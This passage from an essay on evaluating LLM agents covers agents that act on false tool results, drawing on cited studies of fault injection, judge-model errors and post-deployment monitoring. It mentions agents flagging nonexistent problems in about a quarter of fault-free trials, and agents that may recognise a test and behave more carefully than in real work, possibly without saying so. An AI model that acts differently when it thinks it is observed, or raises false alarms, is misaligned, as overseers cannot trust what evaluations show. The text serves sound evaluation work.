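Adding agentic prompts might not fill the gap, because each prompt tests a point in the Spec, and the October 2025 version had no rule for uneven tools. Testers would need such a rule or a separate test like the one proposed here.

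### Whether the agent had evidence of the error

An agent that uses a wrong rent figure may have ignored evidence against it or never seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this distinction in 1,191 runs with injected faults, across five models and simulated airline and retail tasks. For each fault, the paper recorded when the agent first received information contradicting the false result and when the agent first used that result.

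In one kind of fault, a tool reported that it had changed a flight booking when it had not. An agent could discover this by reading the booking again. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. They had seen the unchanged booking beforehand in only 17 of those 101 runs, saw it afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57.

GPT-5.6 Luna read the booking first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report only once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never read the booking and relied on the report in all 30 of its runs. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek doesn't check the booking, but it doesn't show what the model would do after seeing the booking contradict the report.

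Another fault moved the return date in the tool's flight booking result to before the outbound flight. Agents could have detected the error from that result alone, but they used the impossible date in all 149 runs.

An agent might misreport the rent on a form because it never opened the page with the annual figure, or because it read that page and ignored the mismatch. Telling the agent to open the page would help only in the first case. A test should therefore record which pages the agent had read before it used the value.

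A warning that the reader misreads 12% of handwritten fields doesn't contradict any particular value. Most handwritten values are right, and using one can be the best choice when little is at stake. The tester should judge that choice by its expected loss and not count every wrong value the agent uses as a failure to heed the warning.

He et al. also distinguish between preventing an error, withdrawing it later and repairing its effects. In 26 of the 27 runs where evidence came late, the agent no longer endorsed the false report at the end. But withdrawing a statement doesn't reverse a payment based on it, so testers have to inspect the final records as well as the agent's last message.

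### False alarms and random refusals

Kraishan found that agents reported problems in about a quarter of fault-free trials, so a test should also measure how often an agent reports problems when the tool's results are correct. To check whether an agent refuses in the right cases, the tester should compare its refusals with the same number made at random.

Gurram tested a simple monitor that withheld answers from suspicious runs. The monitor reduced the number of wrong answers, but no more than withholding the same number of answers at random would have. Reporting only the fall in wrong answers would have made the monitor look useful.

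### Variation between runs

He and colleagues repeated many of their tests with the same model and the same fault. In 11 of 89 cases, the repeats differed in whether the agent received the contradicting evidence before it used the false result, afterwards or never. A single run per field could therefore misrepresent what the agent usually does. The test also needs a variety of forms, because five runs on one handwritten rent figure don't show how the agent handles other people's handwriting.

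Small changes in wording also matter. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the flight booking, the number of runs in which agents reread it fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number in which they relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models were sensitive to rephrased instructions, and used five versions of each task. A tester should likewise try several wordings of the warning about handwriting, since an agent might respond to one and not another.

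### Errors by judges

Many tests use a language model to judge the results, and its mistakes can hide the effect under study. Gurram changed one detail in an agent's first tool call, for instance replacing London with Manchester in a weather query, and compared 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change. The change raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5% according to a program that checked the tool calls and values, but by only 2.5 percentage points according to a panel of three language models that judged the same runs.

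The panel did badly partly because its reference answers described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", without giving the correct temperature. Three human annotators had the same difficulty. They agreed closely with one another, but their majority verdict differed from the program's on 18 runs. The tool data supported the program on 16 of these and the annotators on none, and the other two were ambiguous. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right if none of them has the correct answer.

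Judges can also mistake the presence of a fault for reliance on it. He et al. gave a model judge a description of each fault. In 20 of the runs it assessed, a fault was present but the agent had not relied on it, and the judge wrongly reported reliance in 16 of them. It raised false alarms in 5 of 32 fault-free runs. It identified the exact step where reliance began in only 49% of cases.

Narrow questions are easier for a model to judge. When Yang and colleagues asked a model whether an answer contained a particular wrong value, it agreed with the human majority in 98.5% of 200 search cases. For the form reader, ordinary code can compare the rent in the final record with the true rent and count checks and refusals, so the model only needs to judge the warnings. Before using it, the tester can follow OpenAI's practice of writing sample responses, having people label them and confirming that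 the model agrees with the labels. The samples should include both a specific warning about the rent and a general disclaimer.

### Unrealistic faults and recognisable tests

Invented errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones, so the safest errors to test with are the form reader's own mistakes on forms with known answers. At a 12% error rate, an office would have to verify about 1,670 handwritten fields to collect 200 real errors, at a cost of about £3,300. Typed fields have a 1% error rate, so the same number of errors would require 20,000 fields and cost £40,000. A more practical approach is to use real errors for handwriting and copy the same substitutions, such as a 1 misread as a 7, onto typed forms.

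An agent that recognises a test may take more care than it does in ordinary work. Invented names, a reader that is wrong half the time and an unlikely claim about handwriting could each reveal the test. Testers can reduce the risk by using real forms with personal details changed and by placing single test fields among ordinary ones. If they can read the agent's reasoning, they can also count the runs in which it mentions a test and report those separately. An agent may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the most useful comparison is with its behaviour in real work.

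### Monitoring after deployment

Once the agent is in use, its operators can count from its logs how often it checks, warns and declines for each kind of field, even without knowing the true values. Suppose it processes 200 handwritten rents a week and normally checks 95% of them. The weekly figure would usually vary by chance between about 92% and 98%, so a fall to 85% after a model update would stand out within a week. Rabanser and colleagues recommend automatic tests of this kind whenever a model, prompt or surrounding software changes.

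Measuring adoption and false rejection requires knowing the true values. The office could pay a clerk £200 a week to check 50 typed and 50 handwritten results, chosen at random regardless of what the agent did with them. In three months, the clerk would find about 78 wrong handwritten values but only six or seven wrong typed ones. Measuring how the agent handles typed errors would take a much larger sample, or planted errors that the office blocks from taking effect.

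The sample has to be random, because if clerks see only the values that the agent doubts, the office learns nothing about errors the agent accepted. When the agent declines a value, the office should record both the reader's figure and the one the applicant gives by phone, so that it can tell which refusals were necessary. Lin and colleagues raise the same sampling problem for confidence scores used to decide when an agent stops, since the score then determines which cases the tester sees.

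Monitoring should also cover the costs that determine the agent's best policy. If clerks start catching 60% of errors instead of 90%, or a queue raises the cost of declining from £10 to £30, the best policy can change even though the agent and the reader have not. An office that still compared the agent with the old policy would then misjudge which of its choices were mistakes.
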